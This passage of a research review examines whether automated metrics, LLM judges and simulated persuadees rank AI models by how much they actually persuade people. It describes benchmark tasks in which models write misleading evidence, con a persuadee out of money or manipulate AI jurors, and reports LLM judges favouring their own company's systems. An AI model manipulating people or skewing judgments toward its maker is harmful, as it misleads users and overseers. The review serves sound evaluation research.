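Regulators have accepted a surrogate on trial-level evidence alone. In December 2025 the FDA qualified the change in hip bone density over 24 months as a replacement for counting fractures in late-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs. Trials that count fractures need several thousand participants over several years, but in simulations, trials of about 500 participants that measured bone density generally led to the same conclusions. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) points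 out that the decision doesn't establish that a patient's change in bone density predicts whether that patient will break a bone.

Trial-level validity can also decline. Buyse and colleagues report that time to disease progression was once an excellent surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later meta-analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. One likely reason is that doctors had gained more treatments to use after progression, so survival depended less on the first drug. A new drug that works differently from earlier ones can cause the same problem, but doesn't always. For bone density, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) found in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* that the relation held for drugs with different mechanisms. Similarly, a persuasion metric might work for the models used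 to validate it but fail for a later model that persuades in a new way.

### From patients to messages

In the analogy with persuasion, a patient corresponds to a message or conversation, and a treatment to an AI model or a way of using one. The metric's score is the surrogate, and the change in attitude is the final outcome. Individual-level surrogacy corresponds roughly to validity at the message level. Trial-level surrogacy corresponds to validity at the model or condition level, where a difference in average scores should predict a difference in persuasion effects.

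The analogy is imperfect because each patient has one surrogate value and one outcome, while a fixed message can have thousands of readers. Individual-level surrogacy therefore combines two things that are separate for messages, how persuasive the text is and how persuadable the reader is. A conversation is a closer match because it has only one recipient.

A medical surrogate also carries information about the patient, because doctors measure it in the patient's body. Most persuasion metrics use only the text. In a conversation, a text-only score can still be high merely because the other person was easy to persuade, since that person helps shape the text. This can't happen when researchers assign fixed messages to readers at random. Similarly, only conversations have an equivalent of doctors reacting to a remaining tumour, because a persuader can notice that the other person is unmoved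 and change tactics.

### LLM judges on single verdicts and on rankings

Studies of LLM judges are a closer parallel because they compare AI models by scoring texts, although most measure general quality rather than persuasion. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, five judges reassessed 4,000 comparisons among nine AI systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous models' answers to their request and vote for the better one. Because every comparison had a human vote, the researchers could calculate agreement on both single verdicts and rankings from the same data.

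They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.667 means 30 pairs are in the same order and 6 are reversed.

| Judge | Kappa with single human votes | τ with the human ranking | Pairs in the human order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 |
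| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 |

Before collecting these verdicts, the researchers predicted a clear split, with a median kappa below 0.6 and a median τ above 0.8. The median kappa fell below 0.6 as predicted, at 0.217, but the median τ was only 0.667. The judges were therefore poor at matching single votes and ranked systems less well than earlier work had suggested.

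The low kappas partly reflect how the study measured agreement. Each human verdict was one vote by one user, who may have had unusual taste. The researchers also left out comparisons that users had called a tie, but let the judges call ties. The judges did so in 12% to 22% of cases, and each of those ties counted as a disagreement.

Averaging removed much of this noise for the two best judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite. With samples of only 25 verdicts per pair, they picked the users' favourite at least 95% of the time in 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where users clearly preferred one. Human votes were less consistent, and needed samples of 50 or more to reach that level in eight pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite show the split the researchers had predicted, with a kappa of about 0.3 or less but a nearly correct ranking.

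Averaging did not bring the other three to the same standard on every pair. Opus fell short on 8 of the 23 pairs at every sample size tested, Sonnet on 6 and Luna on 16. Their errors depended on which company had made the system. Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems more than users did, and both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while users ranked it seventh. Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's systems even more strongly. It ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor performance, but without Luna the median τ would still have been only 0.778.

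These τ values are imprecise because they are based on only nine systems. The difference between 0.667 and 0.889 comes from four pairs of systems, and random errors alone could have produced every judge's τ. The stronger evidence for systematic error is therefore the difference in how the judges treated each company's systems.

### Choosing a judge by its accuracy on single items

In that study, no judge had a higher kappa but a lower τ than another. The judge that best matched single votes was also one of the two best at ranking models. Choosing a judge for ranking by its agreement with single votes becomes less reliable when there are more judges.

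*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges, consisting of eight reward models and ten language models that were each asked for verdicts in four ways. Each judge scored answers by 63 systems to 500 requests, and the best judge's ranking of the systems correlated with a ranking based on human votes at τ = 0.83. Judges that did better on RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy on single comparisons, didn't always rank systems better. But the two tests differ in more than level. RewardBench uses different texts and slightly different prompts, and developers of reward models may have tuned them to do well on it.

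Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, removed most of that difficulty. Using one set of texts with human preferences, they ordered candidate judges by how often each picked the text people preferred, and again by how well its combined verdicts ranked the systems that wrote the texts. The two orders differed substantially, even though the requests and systems were the same. The orders were much more alike when the researchers ordered judges by how well they ranked systems on two different sets of requests. So a judge's skill at ranking systems on one set of requests was a better guide to its ranking skill on another set than its accuracy on single items was to its ranking skill on the same set.

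In one search-engine study, AI judges were fairly good at single items but almost useless for ranking systems. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had versions of Google's Gemini judge whether documents were relevant to a query, and used those judgments to score 14 programs that put search results in order. For the three larger judges, kappa with human assessors was between 0.27 and 0.46 when relevance was scored as yes or no, but τ with the human ranking of the programs was only between 0.03 and 0.14. These judges agreed with humans on single items about as well as, or better than, the best judge in the Chatbot Arena study, but ranked systems worse than that study's worst judge. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

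The ranking failed because the judges overrated programs that were also built on language models. Balog and colleagues included six artificial orderings made from the human assessors' own labels, one perfect and five with deliberate mistakes. On one dataset, human labels gave the perfect ordering a score of 0.892 and a program based on Gemini 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the scores were 0.864 and 0.947. The test somewhat disadvantages the judges, because an ordering built from human labels gets full credit even where those labels are wrong. Still, the same judges reached a τ of 0.60 on one dataset and 0.87 on the other when the comparison included only the six artificial orderings, so they could distinguish better orderings from worse ones when the programs they overrated were left out.

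### How the choice of systems changes the result

Rank agreement is easier to achieve when the systems differ widely in quality, as Deutsch and colleagues found for summaries. Suppose a metric can tell strong models from weak ones but ranks the models within each group at random. Tested on five strong models, it has an expected τ of zero. With five weak models added, there are 45 pairs. The metric orders all 25 pairs of a strong and a weak model correctly and, on average, half of the other 20, so its expected τ rises to 0.56 even though it still can't tell which strong model is best.

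Gao and colleagues measured this effect with 18 systems. Across the full set, the best judges' rankings had a rank correlation above 0.9 with human rankings. When the researchers counted only pairs of systems with similar human ratings, agreement fell sharply for almost all the judges, including by 25 points in one example with GPT-4o as the judge. Noise in the human ratings is unlikely to be the main reason, because they had left out pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped.

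The wide range of systems may also explain some of the good results in *JuStRank*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by 2024 standards, reached a τ of 0.78, close to the best judge's 0.83. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests of judges differ substantially from how developers use judges, and examines pairs of systems closer in capability.

Adding systems raises rank agreement only if the metric ranks them roughly correctly. Balog and colleagues warn that including more systems of varied quality can inflate the correlation, but in their own data, adding the other eight programs to the six artificial orderings lowered τ from at least 0.60 to at most 0.14. A τ reported without the list of systems is therefore hard to interpret.

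### Perceived persuasiveness in debates

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing persuasion itself at both levels. (This is not the Robinson of the census figures.) They staged 192 text debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and 9 AI systems, made by running GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium in three set-ups each. In the basic set-up, the model wrote its replies directly. In the second, several copies of the model shared the work of writing each reply. In the third, these copies also had a database of political arguments.

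Readers then compared pairs of short excerpts from different debates and chose the one whose first speaker was more persuasive, or rated the two equally persuasive. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs. Their agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa for any number of raters, was 0.188.

The combined ranking was much clearer. All nine AI systems placed above all 13 students, and rankings from separate demographic groups of readers were mostly close to the overall one. Each debater's position rested on 882 judgments, so much of the disagreement between readers averaged out. The wide range of debaters also helped. Of the 231 possible pairs, 117 consist of an AI system and a student, so a ranking that put the AI systems first but was random within each group would have an expected τ of 0.51 with the full ranking. The order among the nine AI systems is probably less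 certain because their estimated strengths were close together, but the study gives no confidence intervals.

These results show that people can disagree about single texts and still produce a fairly stable ranking of the writers. The alpha of 0.188 measures agreement between human readers, so the results don't show how well an automated metric works on single texts.

The study included an automated measure but compared it with readers' judgments only at the level of the ranking. During each debate, software classified every sentence as a type of move, such as a claim, a reason or a concession. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. This logical scoring ranked a student first and mixed students with AI systems throughout the top ten. The system that combined several copies of GPT-4o with the database, which readers ranked first, came 13th. The two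 rankings put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.24.

Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between rhetorical polish and logical strength. They may be right, but the logical ranking is weak evidence for it. The ranking rests on 192 outcomes, with only a handful of debates for each student, so some of the difference between the rankings may be chance. The AI debaters also judged whether they themselves had conceded, so a model that rarely conceded could score well without arguing well. Mistral Medium in its basic set-up came second without ever debating a human.

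The readers judged which speaker seemed more persuasive, so their ranking doesn't measure persuasion effects either. Nobody recorded the readers' own opinions on healthcare, immigration or welfare before and after reading, and there was no control group. A metric that reproduced this ranking perfectly would still need testing against changes in attitude.

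## Do automated metrics order AI models by how much they persuade people?

The direct way to check whether automated metrics order models by persuasiveness is to compare two rankings of the same models, one from an experiment that measures changes in people's attitudes and one from an automated metric. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) ranks models using experiments on people, as do Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked fifteen models with nine automated methods, but neither of the other two studies tested any of those fifteen, so most of the evidence on whether the metrics rank models correctly is indirect.

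### The rankings a metric would have to match

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The chatbots argued about whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. A placebo group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. They measured the effect as the difference between the chatbot and placebo groups in the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so it isn't on the same scale as the 0–100 ratings Hackenburg and colleagues used.

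In August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues, at 22.4 percentage points (pp) on tuition and 15.9 on the minimum wage. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 took the last two places, in a different order on each issue. The November experiment tested three newer models alongside Grok 4, and this time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Half the chatbots had a prompt that simply asked them to persuade, and half had the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025.

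| Model (November 2025) | Effect, both prompts (pp) | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

With both prompts combined, the models ranked in the same order on each issue. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, the four effects were 16.7, 14.5, 13.6 and 10.7 percentage points, each with a standard error of 1.4. The 6-point gap between Claude and Grok is about three times its standard error, but any of the gaps between neighbouring models could be due to chance.

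Because the human measurements contain error, even a perfect metric probably wouldn't correlate perfectly with these results. The highest correlation it could show is called the noise ceiling. Sampling error accounts for at most about a third of the variance among the four minimum-wage effects, which puts the noise ceiling at roughly √(1 − 0.32), or 0.8, though four models are too few to estimate it well.

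The last two columns of the table are a bigger problem for a single ranking. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt, and the rank correlation between the two orders is −0.4. The standard errors for GPT-5 are 4.0 and 2.9 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in August, falling from 17.1 pp to 12.7, with standard errors of about 1.2. A metric that gives each model one score can't match both columns. A fair test has to use the same prompts when the metric scores the models as when people talk to them.

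Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, with 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive, ahead of GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The first two differed by only 1.25 pp, but the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). None of these models was in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, so we can't use the two human rankings to check each other either.

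Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rankings can help test a metric but don't show which current model persuades people most. An older experiment by Hackenburg and others compared 24 models on single messages instead of conversations, and its most advanced models were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models were more persuasive in that experiment, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for basic competence, such as staying on topic.

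### Nine methods and fifteen models

The fifteen models that Dementaviciute and colleagues ranked ran from Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude-Fable-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol. The same model, GPT-4.1 mini, played every simulated persuadee, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a method needed one. The nine methods include Rationale, Rewrite Text, Subjective Opinion, Reduce Meat, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, along with three others:

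- In False Claim, the evaluated model writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question. The persuadee reads it and answers the question.
- In Benign Request, the evaluated model tries to talk a reluctant persuadee into something harmless, and the judge grades the attempt.
- In Mislead Debate, the evaluated model defends a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question while two other agents try to agree on an answer.

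Seven different models came first on at least one method. Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two methods and last on another.

Noisy measurement could produce this kind of disagreement, so the researchers checked how consistently each method scored the models. They repeatedly split a method's test items into random halves and correlated the models' scores on the two halves, adjusting for each half being shorter than the full test. Eight methods had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. Mislead Debate's was only 0.74, and the researchers left it out of most later analyses. Its low reliability seems to come largely from a cap they had put on message length. Without the cap the method was reliable, but its new ranking of the models correlated at only 0.21 with the old one.

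| Method | Task | Reliability | Correlation with the other methods' mean ranking | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational persuasion | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Rational persuasion | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Rational persuasion | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Rational persuasion | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Rational persuasion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
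| MakeMeSay | Manipulation | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulation | 0.97 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Manipulation | 0.98 | −0.37 | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Manipulation | 0.74 | 0.39 | Not calculated |

The eight reliable methods ranked the models differently. The mean rank correlation across all pairs of methods was 0.25, and the highest for any pair was 0.73. Correcting for measurement noise raised the mean only to 0.29. Individual rankings were fairly stable when the judge or persuadee changed. Replacing GPT-4o with a Claude model as judge reproduced the Rationale and MakeMeSay rankings almost exactly, and the new Benign Request ranking correlated with the original at 0.73. Replacing the persuadee produced two rankings that correlated with the originals at 0.77 and 0.83. The mean correlation between methods is less certain than the individual rankings, because another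 set of fifteen models might have given a mean anywhere from about 0 to 0.5.

Most of the agreement came from the weaker models. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran on their own hardware and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Nearly every method ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but the methods did not agree on how to rank the frontier models, which matter most for safety.

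The figure for frontier models is less certain than its published interval of −0.16 to 0.19 suggests, because that interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. The rank correlation between two unrelated orderings of five models has a standard error of 0.5, and averaging 28 pairs of methods reduces this error less than one might expect, because all the pairs share the same five models. Frontier models also differ less in capability, which makes it harder for even decent metrics to agree, as with the summarisation systems that Deutsch and colleagues studied. Still, if any of these methods could order frontier models by a shared quality of persuasiveness, most of the others can't be measuring it well.

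### Refusals lower the agreement

Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. When they excluded refused and empty attempts, the mean correlation among the eight methods rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the rise came from removing Claude-Fable-5.1's zero on MakeMeSay, which it refused to play at all. Nearly all of the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude-Fable-5.1 and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every request to play a con artist.

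Models can also decline without refusing openly, and software that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" won't detect this. In False Claim, GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever refused openly, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of arguing for it. Counting both kinds of refusal, models declined in anywhere from 12% of paragraphs (LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B) to 84% (Claude-Fable-5.1). Models that declined more often scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.81, so False Claim mostly ranked models by how often they agreed to argue for the false claim.

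Among only the paragraphs that did support the false claim, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. Counting only these paragraphs also raised False Claim's average correlation with the other reliable methods from −0.26 to 0.38. But a model that declines most of the time may support the false claim mainly on questions where the false answer is least harmful or most believable, which would inflate its success rate. A fairer test would compare all the models on the same questions, or use versions of the models from before their final safety training, as OpenAI did when it evaluated its own models with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

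Whether a metric should count refusals depends on what the human experiment measured. The chatbots never refused in the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, and Claude refused once in November. The human rankings therefore reflect how well each model persuades when it complies, and a metric meant to match them should leave refusals out. Counting refusals as failures shows what a scammer could get from a released model, so Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately from success.

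### How much of a persuasion score is general capability?

To see whether the metrics measured anything besides model capability, the researchers gave each of the fifteen models a capability score, the average of its results on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) and IFEval (following instructions). Correlations with this score ranged from 0.90 for Subjective Opinion to −0.57 for False Claim. Subjective Opinion's ranking was closer to the capability ranking than to any other persuasion method's ranking. False Claim's correlation was negative because the more capable models declined its task more often.

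Removing the part of each ranking that capability predicts lowered the mean correlation among the eight methods from 0.25 to 0.15. Some pairs changed much more. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so capability accounted for all of their agreement. The correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat rose from −0.11 to 0.39.

Across a wide range of models, more capable ones seem to persuade people better, so a metric's strong correlation with capability isn't necessarily a fault. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which people discussed nine controversial topics with various models. A model's general capability had a strong positive correlation with its success at changing people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that a tenfold increase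 in training compute, their measure of scale, went with an extra 1.59 percentage points of persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13).

The relation was much weaker among models that companies had trained for release, at an estimated 0.32 pp per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o persuaded people more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both thought to be considerably larger. It also outperformed its earlier version by more than 3 pp, although the two differed only in later training. Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between benchmark results and persuasion. xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. Yet Grok 4 had the smallest overall effect on people in November and was among the two least persuasive models in August.

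A metric that mainly reflects capability could therefore separate tiny models from frontier ones but fail to order the frontier models. This fits Dementaviciute and colleagues' finding that their methods agreed at the bottom of the range but not at the top. An MMLU-Pro score would be the obvious baseline for any such study, because there is little reason to run a persuasion metric that doesn't predict people's attitudes better than a test of knowledge and reasoning does.

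### Rational persuasion and manipulation

The eight methods divide fairly neatly by whether they require the model to deceive. The five that allow it to succeed honestly had a mean correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three that require deception had a mean correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other five. Claude-Fable-5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five honest tasks and in the bottom two on all three deceptive ones.

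The evidence for this division is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the methods, so one was likely to look good by chance. The p-value for this grouping was 0.036 before they corrected for the number of attempts and 0.39 afterward. The gap also shrank by about two thirds when they adjusted for capability, and by a similar amount when they excluded refusals. The division may therefore reflect capable models declining the deceptive tasks rather than a separate skill of manipulation.

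*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) also found almost no agreement in how different manipulation tasks ranked models. The study tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments and measured how much each model manipulated. In one environment, a scripted buyer asked about a product, and a program checked the model's answers against the product's real defects. In another, the model could exploit a group sharing a common pool of tokens. When the instructions permitted manipulation, the mean rank correlation between five of the environments was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in the sales task.

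Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. That may be right, but their scores measure different things. The sales score is the share of false or misleading answers, the token score is how much the model kept for itself, and the debate score is how far the model moved the beliefs of a panel of AI jurors. A model that lies readily would probably score differently on these from a model that argues well. Some of the rankings also rest on little data, with only 18 games per model for the common pool when the instructions are held fixed. No people took part, so only the debate score gives any evidence of success at persuasion, and only with AI jurors.

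The five honest methods are the natural ones to compare with the human rankings, because Chen and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues measured political persuasion, mostly by argument, and the models they tested hardly ever refused. Claude came first in both experiments by Chen and colleagues, and a later Claude model did well on four of the five honest methods. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the rest of the rankings would match, because it concerns only one model family and the models are a year apart.

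### What disagreement implies about accuracy

Disagreement among metrics limits their average accuracy, and it can be measured without human data. If there is a true ranking of the models, for example by their average effect on attitudes in political conversations, two metrics that rank the models very differently can't both be close to it.

The limit is easy to derive. Convert each method's ranks, and the true ranks, to standard scores with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then average the m methods' standard scores for each model. The variance of this average is (1 + (m − 1)r)/m, where r is the mean correlation between pairs of methods. The covariance between the average and the true ranking is simply the mean of the methods' correlations with the true ranking. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the true ranking is 1. Therefore

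mean correlation with the true ranking ≤ √((1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m)

The limit is √(0.89 ÷ 2), or 0.67, for two methods that correlate at −0.11, like False Claim and Reduce Meat. It is 0.59 for eight methods with a mean correlation of 0.25, and 0.35 for eight with a mean correlation of zero, as among the frontier models.

| Set of methods and models | Methods (m) | Mean correlation (r) | Highest possible average correlation with any true ranking |
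|---|---|---|---|
| All reliable methods, fifteen models | 8 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| The same, without refusals | 8 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| The same, ten smaller models | 8 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| The same, five frontier models | 8 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Rational persuasion methods, fifteen models | 5 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Manipulation methods, fifteen models | 3 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

These limits are approximate because the published means use a transformation that makes them differ slightly from plain averages, and because r is uncertain. If the mean correlation for all fifteen models were 0.5, the top of its interval, the limit for eight methods would be 0.75.

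The methods reach the limit only if the true ranking exactly matches the order their average gives. Otherwise they do worse, and there is no similar lower limit, because eight methods could agree perfectly and all be wrong. The 0.80 for the rational persuasion methods therefore shows only that their disagreement doesn't rule out high accuracy, and it shouldn't be read as an estimate of how accurate they are.

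The limit also applies to the average, not to each method. One of the eight could match the true ranking perfectly, but the other seven could then average no more than 0.53, and the agreement figures can't be used to tell which one it would be. Rationale correlates at 0.85 with the mean ranking of the others, which could be because it is accurate or because it shares their errors, and its correlation with capability is 0.65.

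There may also be no single true ranking. The model that is best at changing people's views on the minimum wage is not necessarily the best at getting them to send money to a stranger. MakeMePay could then be an accurate measure of fraud and Subjective Opinion an accurate measure of political persuasion, even though they rank models differently. The limit would still apply to each outcome separately, so most of the eight methods would have to be poor measures of political persuasion, and most would have to be poor measures of fraud. When someone reports "the persuasiveness" of a frontier model from one of these scores, a different choice of task could have put the model almost anywhere in the ranking.

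### Simulated persuadees that agree for the wrong reasons

Dementaviciute and colleagues found that swapping one simulated persuadee for another changed the rankings only moderately. But both persuadees were ordinary language models, and they may respond to persuasion in similar ways that differ from how people respond. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people who had said whether a reply changed their view, and found that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

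In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models persuaded simulated persuadees. They used five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a dummy persuader that only repeated one sentence, such as "This proposition is true", followed by the proposition. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each of three simulated persuadees. The first was an ordinary language model. The second was a language model that also received a description of how a person's beliefs on the topic fit together. The third kept track of its beliefs as explicit probabilities and updated them by a fixed procedure after each argument.

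The dummy ranked second of six with the ordinary language model, first with the language model that had the description, and last with the persuadee that tracked probabilities. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left the ordinary model's belief almost unchanged at 3%, while the dummy's repeated sentence moved it to 92%. The order of the real models also changed with the persuadee. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive with the probability-tracking persuadee than with the other two.

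People are very unlikely to find a repeated sentence more convincing than the arguments of almost every frontier model, so this result is good evidence against rankings that use an ordinary language model as persuadee. It is weaker evidence for rankings that use the probability-tracking persuadee. An LLM judge rated that persuadee about as humanlike as real participants (81 points to their 80) and gave the ordinary model 65. But the persuadees differed very little in how closely they reproduced the belief changes of particular people. All the human participants talked with GPT-5, so the data contain no human ranking of the models to compare with the persuadees' rankings. The 2026 experiments on people by Hackenburg and colleagues included two of the five models, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, but this allows only one comparison between models.

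The dummy persuader is an easy check to add to any metric of this kind. If a method ranks the dummy above a frontier model, researchers know without recruiting participants that the method has failed. Dementaviciute and colleagues did not include a dummy in any of the nine methods they ran.

### Scores and human results for the same models

It is hard to find a study that compares one of these persuasion scores with measured attitude change for the same dozen or so models, though one may exist. A few studies make partial comparisons. In debates staged by Robinson and colleagues, nine AI systems received both an automated logical score and human judgments. Excluding the students, the two rankings of these systems have a rank correlation of −0.37. With only nine systems, chance could easily produce a correlation that far from zero, and the human judgments didn't measure attitude change.

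There is much better data on the count of fact-checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) counted the claims in more than 91,000 conversations for which they also had people's attitudes before and after. Across all the randomised conditions in their experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect (a correlation of about 0.66). Among only the models that companies had trained for release, it accounted for 75% (a correlation of about 0.87).

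That result comes closest to showing that a simple automated score can order AI systems by how much they persuade people. However, the conditions differed in model, prompt and persuasion training at once, so the figures don't show how well the count orders models that use the same prompt.

When only prompts are compared, those that produced more claims tended to persuade more, but the estimate is imprecise. Each model in the experiments used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values or giving facts and evidence. The correlation between a strategy's average number of claims and its average persuasive effect was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Because there were only eight strategies and one produced far more claims than the rest, the correlation depends heavily on that one. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims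 per conversation when its prompt asked for facts and fewer than 10 otherwise.

The number of claims predicted the size of some persuasion gains better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that their most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 pp, against 9.4 for the average condition. Those combinations made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. At 0.30 pp per claim, the rate from the comparison of prompts, the extra claims would account for 5.0 of the additional 6.5 points. But when the researchers used a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies of open-source models, the number of claims rose by only 1.15 while the effect rose by 2.32 pp. The same rate would correctly predict an increase, but of only about 0.35 pp. It missed most of the improvement, presumably because the chosen replies were better in ways that counting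 claims doesn't capture.

Chen and colleagues' results are a more serious difficulty. The same information prompt gave no overall persuasive advantage in either of their experiments. In the November experiment, it was associated with larger effects for Claude and Grok and smaller effects for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The researchers didn't count claims, but they had GPT-5.2 rate the conversations for ten features, and by those ratings every model cited more sources and numbers with the information prompt. GPT-5 therefore seems to have been less persuasive with the prompt even though it gave people more facts.

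This wasn't a fixed trait of OpenAI's models. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o gained the most from the information prompt. Chen and colleagues think the different choice of models is one likely reason for the conflicting results. The topics may also have contributed, since Chen and colleagues used only two issues, both familiar from American politics, while Hackenburg and colleagues used hundreds. If people had already heard the main facts about the minimum wage, more facts might not have helped.

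The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues again found that claims and persuasion were closely related across conditions, so the GPT-5 result doesn't overturn the general pattern. It does show that the pattern can fail for a particular model, and nobody would have known which one without human data. If the ratings for sources and numbers are a fair guide to the number of claims, a claim count would have favoured the information prompt for all four November models and would have been right about two of them.

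## Can automated metrics tell which message or conversation will persuade?

Automated metrics are usually only slightly better than chance at picking the more persuasive of two texts. The margin is hard to establish because experiments measure the effects of single messages so imprecisely that even a perfect metric would often appear to fail.

### How well a perfect metric would do

Suppose attitudes among people who read the same message have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 0–100 scale, and the true effects of different messages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An experiment estimates a message's effect from its readers' average attitude. With n readers per message, chance alone gives these averages a standard deviation of 20 ÷ √n. For 50 readers that is 2.8 points, almost twice the standard deviation of the true effects, so most of the variation in the measured effects is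 noise.

The noise ceiling is the square root of the share of the variance that isn't noise:

noise ceiling = √(1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 20² ÷ n))

| Readers per message | Noise ceiling | How often a perfect metric picks the message with the higher measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.47 | 66% |
| 200 | 0.73 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 87% |

The last column assumes that effects and errors follow bell curves. Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates the metric's correlation with the true effects. For example, an observed correlation of 0.25 in an experiment with 50 readers per message implies a correlation of about 0.53 with the true effects.

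This correction depends on the assumed spread of the true effects, which is hard to know. Evidence from political advertising suggests that 1.5 points is realistic and perhaps on the high side. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Its three estimates of the standard deviation of the ads' true effects were 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ceiling would be only 0.62 even with 1,000 readers per message.

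O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 common choices about how to write a message, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments, and found that these also have small effects on average. Texts by AI models of very different ability may vary more in persuasiveness, which would raise the maximum accuracy a metric could reach.

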